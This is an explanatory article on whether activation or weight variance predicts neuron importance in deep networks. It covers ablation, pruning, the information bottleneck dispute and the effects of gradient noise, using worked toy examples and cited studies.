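# Does the variance of activations or weights identify important neurons in deep networks?

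## What it means for a neuron to vary and to matter

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of neurons. A deep network has several layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Networks vary widely in size. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 neurons in one hidden layer and 10 in the next in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. A small language model that Mishra (2026) examined in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* has 250,880 neurons, with 8,960 in each layer.

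Some of these neurons presumably matter more than others, and a reasonable guess is that they are the ones that vary, since a neuron whose output never changes can hardly help the network tell a cat from a dog. How good this guess is depends heavily on which of the several meanings of "vary" and "matter" we use.

### Activations, weights and their variances

Two lines of notation describe a layer and the step that follows it:

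h = f(Wx + b)

y = Vh + c

Here x is the list of numbers that enter the layer, W is a table of weights with one row per neuron, and b holds a constant (a bias) for each neuron. The nonlinear function f is often the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list h holds the activations, with hᵢ for neuron i. The next layer multiplies h by its own table V and adds its own constants c to give y. Column i of V contains neuron i's outgoing weights, and the neuron affects y only through the product of hᵢ and that column. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) uses the same two equations for the hidden blocks of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In a convolutional network, one set of weights slides across the image and produces a grid of activations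 called a feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) follows the usual convention of counting each feature map as one unit.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong and small when it is right. L is the loss averaged over a dataset. The gradient of L gives the rate at which L changes as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers L. After training, W, b, V and c are fixed, and only x, h and y change from one input to the next.

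Activation variance therefore depends on both the trained network and the dataset it runs on. For neuron i, it is the average of (hᵢ − mᵢ)² over a set of inputs, where mᵢ is the neuron's average activation on that set. Suppose x has two entries, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and a neuron computes h₁ = 2x₁. Over the four possible inputs, its activations are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The mean is 1, every activation is 1 away from it, and the variance is 1. (Berisha and colleagues divide by one less than the number of inputs, which would give 4/3 here but makes almost no difference over thousands of images.) On a dataset containing only inputs with x₁ = 1, the same neuron would have zero variance. Variance also doesn't measure how large the output is. A neuron that always outputs 2 has zero variance, and the bias c could replace it.

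"Weight variance" needs a different definition from activation variance, because a trained network's weights don't change with the input. It can mean the variance of a neuron's weights across a row of W or a column of V. It can also mean how far the weights moved during training, or how much they differ between networks trained from different random starts. Meyes and colleagues, for example, compared the distribution of each neuron's incoming weights before and after training. Finally, it can mean uncertainty about a weight's value. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) gives every weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value, and ranks weights for removal by |μ|/σ.

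These quantities can lead to opposite decisions about what to keep. People who score neurons by activation variance keep the ones with high variance. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) treats high variance, in the sense of uncertainty about a weight's value, as a reason to remove the weight. A weight is also different from a neuron, although some authors use the words loosely. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports experiments on individual weights, with the warning that setting one of them to zero is not equivalent to ablating a conventional neuron.

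### Four senses of "important"

Most experimenters call a neuron important if the network does worse without it. To find out, they ablate the neuron: they fix its activation at some value r that no longer depends on the input, leave all the weights alone, and run the dataset again. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, borrows the notation of causal inference for this and writes the intervention as do(hᵢ := r). The importance of neuron i is then

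ΔLᵢ(r) = L with hᵢ fixed at r, minus L as it was.

One can measure the fall in accuracy instead. A common choice is mean replacement, which sets r to the neuron's average activation mᵢ. Other methods set r to zero, add noise, or copy in the activation from a different input, and the choice can change the result. If r is fixed, the neuron contributes a constant to the next layer, r times its column of V, so one can add that constant to c and delete the neuron.

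A neuron may also seem important because its activation encodes useful information, even if the network doesn't use that information. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied this difference in multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word by 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They ranked the neurons by how well they revealed grammatical properties such as tense or gender, and found that the information neurons encoded only partly overlapped with the information the model used. Two of the rankings came from classifiers trained on the model's activations, and a third used the difference in average activation between, for example, singular and plural words. The third ranking was not especially good at finding neurons from which a separate classifier could recover the property, but the model relied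 more on the neurons it selected than on those selected by the other two. Neuroscientists have the same concern about brain recordings. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing such recordings, includes a measure of how much of the encoded information bears on behaviour, because it could be little or none.

A neuron can also matter through its contribution to one particular output. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) studied an image classifier with 5,484 filters (feature maps, in the terms above) in its hidden layers. For a given photograph, they computed how much of the winning label's score flowed through each filter, starting from a blank image. On average, they had to remove only 3.7 of the filters with the largest shares to change the network's prediction. The important filters differed from photograph to photograph, though some, such as one that detected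 glare, were important for quite different labels. An average over a whole dataset can easily hide a neuron that is decisive for a few inputs.

A neuron's importance can similarly depend on the class of input. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With equally many photographs of each kind, a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. Removing a neuron can also lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others. When Meyes and colleagues removed one neuron from their digit classifier, overall accuracy dropped by 25.4 points while accuracy on the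 digit 5 rose by 5.7.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much these senses can differ. It takes the four inputs from before and should output a positive y, meaning "yes", only when x₁ = 1. Its three neurons are h₁ = 2x₁, an exact copy h₂ = 2x₁, and h₃ = 2x₂. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and 0, and the bias is −2.5, so y = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Right answer | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y | y with h₁ fixed at its mean, 1 | y with h₁ fixed at 0 |
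|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

h₁ determines the answer, so it has one full bit of mutual information with it, and by that measure no neuron could be more important. Yet replacing h₁ with its mean leaves all four answers correct, because the copy h₂ is still there, so h₁ has no importance when measured by accuracy. The replacement does reduce the network's margin for "yes" on the input (1, 0) from 1.5 to 0.5, and the loss reflects this. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−y) when the answer is "yes" and ln(1 + e^y) when it is "no", the average rises from 0.14 to 0.34. If h₁ is fixed at zero instead, the network gets both "yes" inputs wrong and both "no" inputs right, so by this test the neuron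 is indispensable for the "yes" class and irrelevant for the "no" class.

These verdicts are all correct answers to different questions, and disputes about important neurons are sometimes disputes about which question to ask. The word "importance" is best kept for the rise in loss or fall in accuracy under ablation, which an experiment measures directly, with the dataset and the replacement value stated. Even then, one must decide what goes into the loss. Mishra points out that in a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, one can score the words of the reasoning or only those of the final answer, and the two give different rankings of neurons.

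### Why rank neurons, and what a ranking would have to predict

Much of the interest is practical. Large networks take a lot of memory and computation, so engineers prune them by permanently removing weights or whole neurons. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) includes work that chose neurons for removal by the variance of their output across inputs. Berisha and colleagues used the same criterion on a vision transformer, DeiT-Base. Removing 55% of the neurons in its hidden blocks made the model 36% smaller and 1.44 times as fast, and after brief further training it recovered about 99% of its original accuracy.

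Other researchers want to understand what a network does, and perhaps to control it. They use a ranking of neurons to decide which ones to study. Much early work focused on units active only for pictures of cats, which Morcos and Barrett (2018) call "cat neurons" in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. Researchers assumed that a neuron with such a clear meaning must be doing something significant. Ablation is the obvious way to test this assumption.

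*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation in networks as the counterpart of lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a region of the brain does from what goes wrong after damage to it. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell brought the term "ablation" into computing to describe a way of finding out what the parts of a complicated system contribute. Silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically hard, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, but in a network it takes one line of code. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, therefore used a small network that played an arcade game to examine lesion inference itself, lesioning every node and link, singly and in combination. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive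 Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, disabled the neurons most involved in one task in each of six language models. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same broad kind, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. They compare this division of labour to the specialised networks of the human brain.

Ablation tests a neuron's importance directly, but variance takes far less computation to measure. Ablating each neuron of Mishra's model separately would require running the dataset 250,880 times. A single run gives the activation variance of every neuron, and the spread of the weights can be calculated without any data. Meyes and colleagues were looking for such a shortcut, a trait that would reveal a neuron's importance "without the necessity to perform a functional test". Barrett and colleagues asked more generally what predicts overall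 importance, after finding that it had little relation to class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds to one class more than to the others.

The case for activation variance starts from the intuition, stated by Berisha and colleagues, that a neuron that rarely departs from its mean adds little to what the network can express. But in some networks, how much activity varies does not match how much it affects the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had learned two classifications perfectly, one easy and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the network needed both equally for its output. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) reports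 a node whose activity barely fluctuated but whose contribution to the output was large.

The question is whether variance, which can be measured without intervening in the network, predicts the effect of an intervention. For a given trained network, dataset and replacement value, one computes the variance and ΔLᵢ of every neuron and compares the two rankings. The rankings may agree better at one end than at the other. A neuron with zero variance is constant on the dataset, so replacing its activation with the mean changes nothing there. But a neuron with high variance may not matter. In the table above, h₃ varies exactly as much as h₁, but its outgoing weight is zero, so replacing it has no effect.

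## What information theory says about layers and single neurons

In practice, information theory works far better for whole layers than for the neurons in them. Its appeal for ranking neurons is that it measures, in bits, how much information a neuron's output carries about the input, whereas variance shows only that the output changes and so may carry some.

### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

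The entropy of a variable X measures the uncertainty about its value: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). For N equally likely values this is log₂ N, so the four inputs of the toy network above have an entropy of 2 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. From now on, X is the input and Y is the right answer. In the toy network, h₁ and h₃ have the same variance, and each has 1 bit of mutual information with the input. But h₁ also has 1 bit with the answer and h₃ has none, so mutual information distinguishes two neurons that variance does not. Mutual information also doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying h₁ by 100 increases its variance 10,000-fold, but h₁ still reveals only x₁, which is 1 bit.

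Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to extract from X only what bears on Y. One looks for a representation T of the input that solves

min I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where the number β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth, compared with the cost of storing a bit about the input. Suppose T is the toy network's whole hidden layer. It determines both x₁ and x₂, so I(X;T) = 2, I(T;Y) = 1 and the objective is 2 − β. Without h₃, the layer keeps only x₁ and the objective drops to 1 − β. A layer that always outputs the same numbers scores 0. Of these three, the layer without h₃ is best when β is above 1, and the constant layer is best when β is below 1.

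In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, information about the input or the answer cannot increase from one layer to the next. A plot called the information plane shows each layer as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, and the points move during training.

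Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed a small network through training in this way. The input was 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the network had to answer yes or no. Its layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The nonlinear function was tanh, an S-shaped curve whose output lies between −1 and 1. They sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 equal bins over that range, took a layer's list of bin numbers as T, and calculated both coordinates from the 4,096 patterns. They repeated the experiment with 50 random initialisations, each with its own random training sample.

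The 50 networks took very similar paths. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the answer. They then lost information about the input over thousands of epochs, in the compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely responsible for generalisation, a network's success on inputs outside its training set, and that noise in the gradients caused the compression. The benefit depended on having enough data. When they trained on 5% of the patterns instead of 85%, compression also removed a lot of information about the answer.

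### Why the theory treats a layer as one variable

T is an entire layer here because mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation. If one can recover T from φ(T), then I(X;φ(T)) = I(X;T). Two layers that differ by such a transformation occupy the same point in the information plane, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write, "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input".

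A variant of the toy network shows what this leaves out. We drop the copy h₂ and double the outgoing weight of h₁, so that y = 2h₁ − 2.5 and h₃ is still idle. We then replace h₁ and h₃ with two new neurons, u = h₁ + h₃ and v = h₁ − h₃, which have no rectifier because v can be negative. Since h₁ = (u + v)/2, the next layer can compute exactly the same output with y = u + v − 2.5.

| | h₁ | h₃ | u | v |
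|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |
| Activation variance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mutual information with the right answer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Wrong answers out of 4 after mean replacement | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both layers have 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the answer, and both networks give the same output for every input. But the output depends on a single neuron in one network and on two neurons in the other. The two layers sit at the same point in the information plane, so a theory stated in its coordinates can't be used to determine which neuron carries what.

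Neurons may still matter. The networks really do differ in the last row of the table, but the bottleneck theory has no terms for describing that difference. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also wrote that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless, but they based this on a separate argument about the randomness of training.

### What binning does to the measurement

Researchers have disputed the compression phase almost since its discovery, mostly over the bins. A trained network of this kind is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. H(T|X) is therefore 0, and I(X;T) equals the entropy of T. If the 4,096 patterns all produce different activations, whether in a layer or in a single neuron, that entropy is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

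With 30 bins, the estimate for one neuron can't exceed log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and it can be much lower. As the weights grow during training, tanh saturates and most activations get very close to −1 or 1. If half of the patterns fall in the lowest bin and half in the highest, the estimate is 1 bit, even though the computation is still deterministic and the activations are still distinct. Activations of 0.9991 and 0.9994 share a bin, but the next layer multiplies the exact values by its weights, not the binned ones.

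Variance and binned information can rank two states of the same neuron in opposite orders. A tanh neuron whose activations spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3 and a binned information of 4.9 bits. Once it saturates, its variance approaches 1, the highest possible for tanh, while its binned information falls to 1 bit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; earlier version at ICLR 2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that saturation and binning produced the compression phase. After reproducing the original result with the original code, they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that classified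 handwritten digits, using an estimator that assumes a little added noise instead of bins. Softsign, which saturates at both ends but more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none.

They isolated the mechanism by analysing a single hidden neuron, h = f(wx), with a normally distributed input x. When w is small, tanh is nearly linear, and increasing w spreads the activations over more bins. When w is very large, nearly every activation lands in one of the two end bins and about 1 bit remains. The binned information therefore rises and then falls as w grows, resembling the two phases. For ReLU it only rises, because half of the inputs give zero and the activations from the other half spread out without limit.

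The compression depends on where one puts the bin edges, as it should if this account is right. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. With bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, nearest the output, lost information, and only near the end of training, when tanh had saturated so far that the computer rounded different activations to the same number.

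They also tested whether gradient noise drives compression by computing each step from the whole training set, which removes the randomness of small batches. The tanh networks compressed just as strongly, and the ReLU networks still didn't compress. Compression didn't go along with generalisation either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed while overfitting, and linear networks never compressed, whether they generalised well or badly.

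One of their experiments supports part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input didn't go through a compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase. So a network can discard irrelevant information even when I(X;T) for the whole input doesn't fall.

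### The replies, and an exact test

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount how the original authors posted a heated response during the review of the 2018 paper, titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused Saxe's group of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and again found no compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues then applied their own new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and saw the two phases. Lorenzen and colleagues list 6 studies that observed compression, 6 that didn't and 9 with mixed results.

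They avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values (8 bits). The activations were rounded during training and each layer received the rounded values, so the mutual information could be calculated exactly. On the original task, over 50 repetitions, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh network compressed, and none did in the ReLU network. The first results therefore weren't purely an artefact of binning, but the objection that some networks don't compress was also correct.

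However, the exact method gave Lorenzen and colleagues informative results on handwritten digits only when they forced the data through a layer of two neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90%. In that network they saw small compression phases, even with ReLU. Wider networks were over 95% accurate, but almost every layer kept the maximum possible information throughout training, so there was nothing to observe. On the original task, rounding to 4 bits gave results more like the binned estimates, but these networks fitted the data less well. Coarse bins seem to discard distinctions that a network uses.

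Compression can also depend on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Schwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites an experiment by Elad and colleagues in which a ReLU network compressed only when it was trained with weight decay. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. This is compatible with Saxe's counterexamples, since there can be other ways. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks whose activations take only two values, which makes the information finite without binning. It concludes that compression doesn't necessarily indicate better generalisation.

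### What the binned estimates track

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the true quantity is of so little use in a deterministic network. Suppose the nonlinear function is strictly increasing, like tanh. If the inputs form a finite set, then for all but a vanishingly rare choice of weights, different inputs give different activations. I(X;T) is therefore equal to H(X) before, during and after training. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite. Either way it can't fall, and the movements that people had plotted must come from the estimate. (ReLU isn't strictly increasing and can genuinely merge inputs, by turning different negative numbers into zero.)

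The estimates did measure how tightly the activations cluster. To show this, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and sensitive to the weights. Their smallest example is one tanh neuron with four possible inputs, where −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four activations coincide and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the activations separate, and four distinguishable values would carry 2 bits. Then the activations for −1 and −3, and later 1, converge at the lower limit of tanh, and the information dips each time activations merge. Complete merging would leave one cluster of three inputs and another of one, which would carry 0.81 bits.

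They saw the same thing in a noisy version of the original seven-layer network, where information fell as inputs of the same class gathered in the corners of the range. When they added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most saturation, both the clusters and the compression almost disappeared. The network with the penalty reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. Binned entropy also tracked the clustering, so it is a usable measure of clustering even though it is a poor estimate of mutual information.

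In one of their experiments, on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, they sorted each activation into just two bins, and the entropy of every layer still stayed near 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images. With two bins, one neuron can carry at most 1 bit, but a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, more than enough to give each image its own. In that 128-neuron layer, however, the binned entropy of most individual neurons declined steadily during training, so those neurons individually became less able to distinguish images, although the layer as a whole still separated them.

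### Can one score neurons one at a time?

The mutual information values in the table above depend on the toy network's round weights, so ranking the neurons of a real network in the same way may not work. If the idle neuron is changed from h₃ = 2x₂ to h₃ = 2x₂ + 0.001x₁, its activations on the four inputs become 0, 2, 0.001 and 2.001. These are all different, so the activation identifies the input completely and carries the full bit of information about the answer. Yet the neuron's variance has hardly changed, its outgoing weight is still zero, and removing it still has no effect.

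By Goldfeld's argument, nearly every neuron in a deterministic tanh network individually contains all 12 bits of information about the input, and therefore all the information the input contains about the answer. Exact mutual information would rank these neurons equally.

To break the tie one has to choose a resolution, below which two activations count as the same, and this brings variance back. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed with variance Var(h), and one adds normally distributed noise Z of variance σ², then

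I(X; h + Z) = ½ log₂(1 + Var(h)/σ²)

For such neurons, ranking by information at a fixed noise level is the same as ranking by activation variance. This is probably the best information-theoretic justification for the variance score, but it assumes the same noise level for every neuron. Saxe and colleagues point out that in a linear network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights by some number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron has variance 1 and σ² is 0.01, the formula gives 3.3 bits. Rescaling the weights in this way by a factor of 10 lowers the variance to 0.01 and the information to 0.5 bits, even though the network computes the same function and mean replacement has the same effect. The network contains no such noise, so nothing in it determines the right σ² for any neuron.

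### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, try to repair the theory by changing what a network is supposed to compress. Their version rests on synergy, the information that several variables carry only in combination. For input features X₁ to X_N, with X₋ᵢ meaning all of them except the i-th, they define

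Syn(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y) ]

If Y is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1 (XOR), each feature alone gives no information about Y and the two together give 1 bit, so the synergy is 1. If both features are copies of Y, the synergy is 1 − ½(2 + 2) = −1, where the negative sign indicates redundancy. The new objective replaces I(X;T) with the average information that single features and sets of all features but one give about the predictions. This average is computed after a reweighting that emphasises correct predictions.

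Westphal and colleagues found compression with this measure for all five nonlinear functions they tested, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed it only for tanh. They also found it with their measure in image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers. They still rely on binning for most of their estimates, though they repeated the results with another method. Because they redefined the quantity, their finding doesn't show whether I(X;T) falls in ReLU networks.

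Their evidence that synergy helps generalisation is a correlation of −0.79, across image classifiers, between a synergy score and the gap between training and test performance. This score measured how far predictions depended on the combination of an image with the random crops and flips applied to it in training, which is quite different from synergy among the features themselves. The networks also differed in depth, which could explain some of the correlation.

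The new objective is even less useful than the old one for assessing single neurons, because it refers only to input features, predictions and answers, not to hidden layers. The concept of synergy is still useful, though. Imagine a layer of two neurons, one computing x₂ and the other the XOR of x₁ and x₂. Both inputs can be recovered from the two neurons together, so the layer has the full bit about the answer x₁, but neither neuron has any information about it alone. A ranking by each neuron's information about the answer would therefore put both at zero, even though fixing either one at a constant would leave the rest of the network able only to guess.

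In October 2026 Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, took a different way around the estimation problem. Instead of mutual information, they measured how well one can reconstruct what went into a layer from what came out. They took nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and sampled the small patches of input that each layer's filters read. From the layer's output they then reconstructed each patch with a linear decoder. Recoverability is the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder gets back:

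R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

Counting only filters that cover more than one position, the first layer's R² was close to 1 and the last layer's was between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. Most of this difference seems to come from the shape of the layers. The best predictor of R² was effective compression, the number of directions needed to hold 98% of the variance of a layer's input, divided by the layer's number of output channels. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Four layers of ResNet50 had identical dimensions but R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6.

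The effect of training was small by comparison. Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape, given the same patches. The trained layers retained less of their input on average in 10 of 13 models (the nine, plus four trained on smaller images), but the average difference ranged only from −0.103 to +0.039. This is at most weak evidence that learning compresses, and because they examined finished networks, it doesn't show whether compression happens in a separate phase.

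They avoid calling R² information because the two measures can disagree. In a simplified model where they could calculate R² and mutual information exactly, they compared ResNet18's trained filters with random ones. In the three layers after the first, the trained filters carried less mutual information about the input at every noise level (206 bits against 261 in one case). Yet in two of those layers, the trained filters allowed a better reconstruction when the noise was low. R² depends mainly on whether a layer keeps the few directions in which its input varies most. Mutual information also depends on the many directions in which the input varies only slightly, which together can hold a large share of the bits.

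## What gradient noise does to individual neurons

Training is noisy, but the noise also shapes individual neurons in predictable ways, and some neurons reappear in networks trained separately. These findings challenge Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, in which most of training is a random walk of the weights and what each neuron ends up doing is therefore an accident. That account gave them a more direct reason than the information plane for doubting that single neurons mean anything.

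### How batches make gradients noisy

Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be slow. People therefore usually train on batches, which are small random samples of the examples, and call the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For a given weight w, each example i has its own gradient gᵢ, and a step uses the average over a batch of B examples:

w ← w − η (1/B) Σ gᵢ

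The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The batch average equals the full gradient G plus gradient noise, whose mean is zero. If the gradients of single examples have standard deviation s, and the examples in a batch are independent draws, the noise has standard deviation s/√B. The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is then

SNR = |G| √B / s

Suppose s is ten times |G|. With a batch of 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 10|G|/10 = |G|, so the ratio is 1. If the noise is roughly normal, about 16% of batches push the weight the wrong way. With a single example per batch, the ratio is 0.1 and 46% of batches push it the wrong way. Raising the ratio to 10 would take a batch of 10,000.

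A low ratio doesn't mean that the weight is unimportant. Suppose two examples have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². At w = 2 their gradients are +1 and −1, which cancel, so G and the ratio are both zero. Training on one example at a time moves the weight back and forth. Yet setting the weight to zero would raise the average loss from 0.5 to 2.5. The ratio is low because the weight is already at the value that minimizes the average loss.

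Noise also accumulates more slowly than signal. If G stays the same for T steps, the weight drifts by ηT|G|, while noise spreads it by about η√T s/√B. The drift is therefore √T × SNR times as large as the spread. At an SNR of 0.1, the weight's movement can look random from one batch to the next, but the drift equals the spread after 100 steps and is ten times the spread after 10,000.

### Drift, diffusion and the "meaningless" neuron

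Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the mean and standard deviation of the gradients across batches for each layer of their small tanh network, dividing the size of each by the size of the layer's weights. For the first few hundred epochs, which they called the drift phase, the means were much larger than the standard deviations. At around epoch 350 the network entered a diffusion phase, in which the standard deviations were much larger than the means. They held that diffusion causes the compression phase, although Saxe and colleagues later saw compression without any batch noise. The change in the gradients is separate from this causal claim, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also found it with a quite different rule for the correct outputs and in a network for handwritten digits.

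From there they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. During diffusion the weights move almost like a random walk, limited only by the need to keep the training error low.
2. The final weights are therefore one random choice from an enormous number of settings that work about equally well.
3. Since a different choice would have done just as well, nothing about a particular neuron was needed for good performance.
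4. Interpreting a single neuron or weight is therefore "practically meaningless".

They word it that way in their introduction, but later write more cautiously that such attempts "can be meaningless". They report that the incoming weights of different neurons in the same layer were hardly correlated, and take this as evidence that many different networks do equally well.

The last step doesn't follow, because the earlier steps are about all the networks that training might have produced, whereas a neuron's role is a fact about the one it did produce. The toy network's three neurons can be arranged in any of six orders without changing the output, as long as their weights move with them. A layer of 12 neurons has 479,001,600 orders. Chance picks one of them, but the weights are fixed once training is over, and ablating neuron i then changes the loss by a definite amount ΔLᵢ, regardless of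 how the neuron came to have its role.

It does follow that what neuron 7 does in one network is no guide to what neuron 7 does in another, and that it makes no sense to average neurons by position over several training runs. The weak correlation between incoming weights doesn't support the stronger conclusion that no neuron has a role, because it suggests that the neurons in a layer compute different things.

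The slope of the loss limits this random walk. When noise pushes a weight away from its best value, the slope pulls it back, more strongly where the curvature is higher. With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise of standard deviation 1 for every weight, a weight with curvature 1 wanders around its best value with a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 2.2 for a weight with curvature 0.01. Weights therefore wander most where their exact values matter least to the loss. However, *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that noise near a minimum is larger where the curvature is higher, which would narrow the difference.

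A better argument for arbitrariness is that two training runs might divide the same work among their neurons in different ways, as the neurons u and v did with the work of h₁ and h₃. No reordering would then match the neurons of one network to those of the other. We can find out how often this happens by comparing networks.

### How noise removes and duplicates neurons

Chen and colleagues studied what gradient noise does to the neurons themselves, and found that it favours certain arrangements of the weights.

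Suppose a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function, such as tanh or ReLU, maps zero to zero. Its activation is always zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Because those outgoing weights are zero, its activation doesn't affect the loss, so its incoming weights and bias get no gradient either. This holds for every example, so no batch can change the neuron's weights or bias. Similarly, two neurons with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights get the same gradient from every batch, so they stay identical for the rest of training.

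Gradient noise itself can drive weights into such traps. Close to a trap, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance θ from it, so each step multiplies θ by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies θ by 0.75, so after 100 steps with 50 of each, θ has shrunk to less than a millionth of its original size. Because the average factor is 1, the average of θ over all possible runs stays the same, but only because θ becomes huge in a few very rare runs.

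In continuous time the process is

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

where dB is a random increment, ζ is the strength of the noise and μ is the rate at which the loss alone would make θ grow. The logarithm of θ then drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so θ collapses to zero if μ is less than ζ²/2. Near the trap, μ is minus the curvature of the loss. The condition for collapse is therefore

curvature + ζ²/2 > 0

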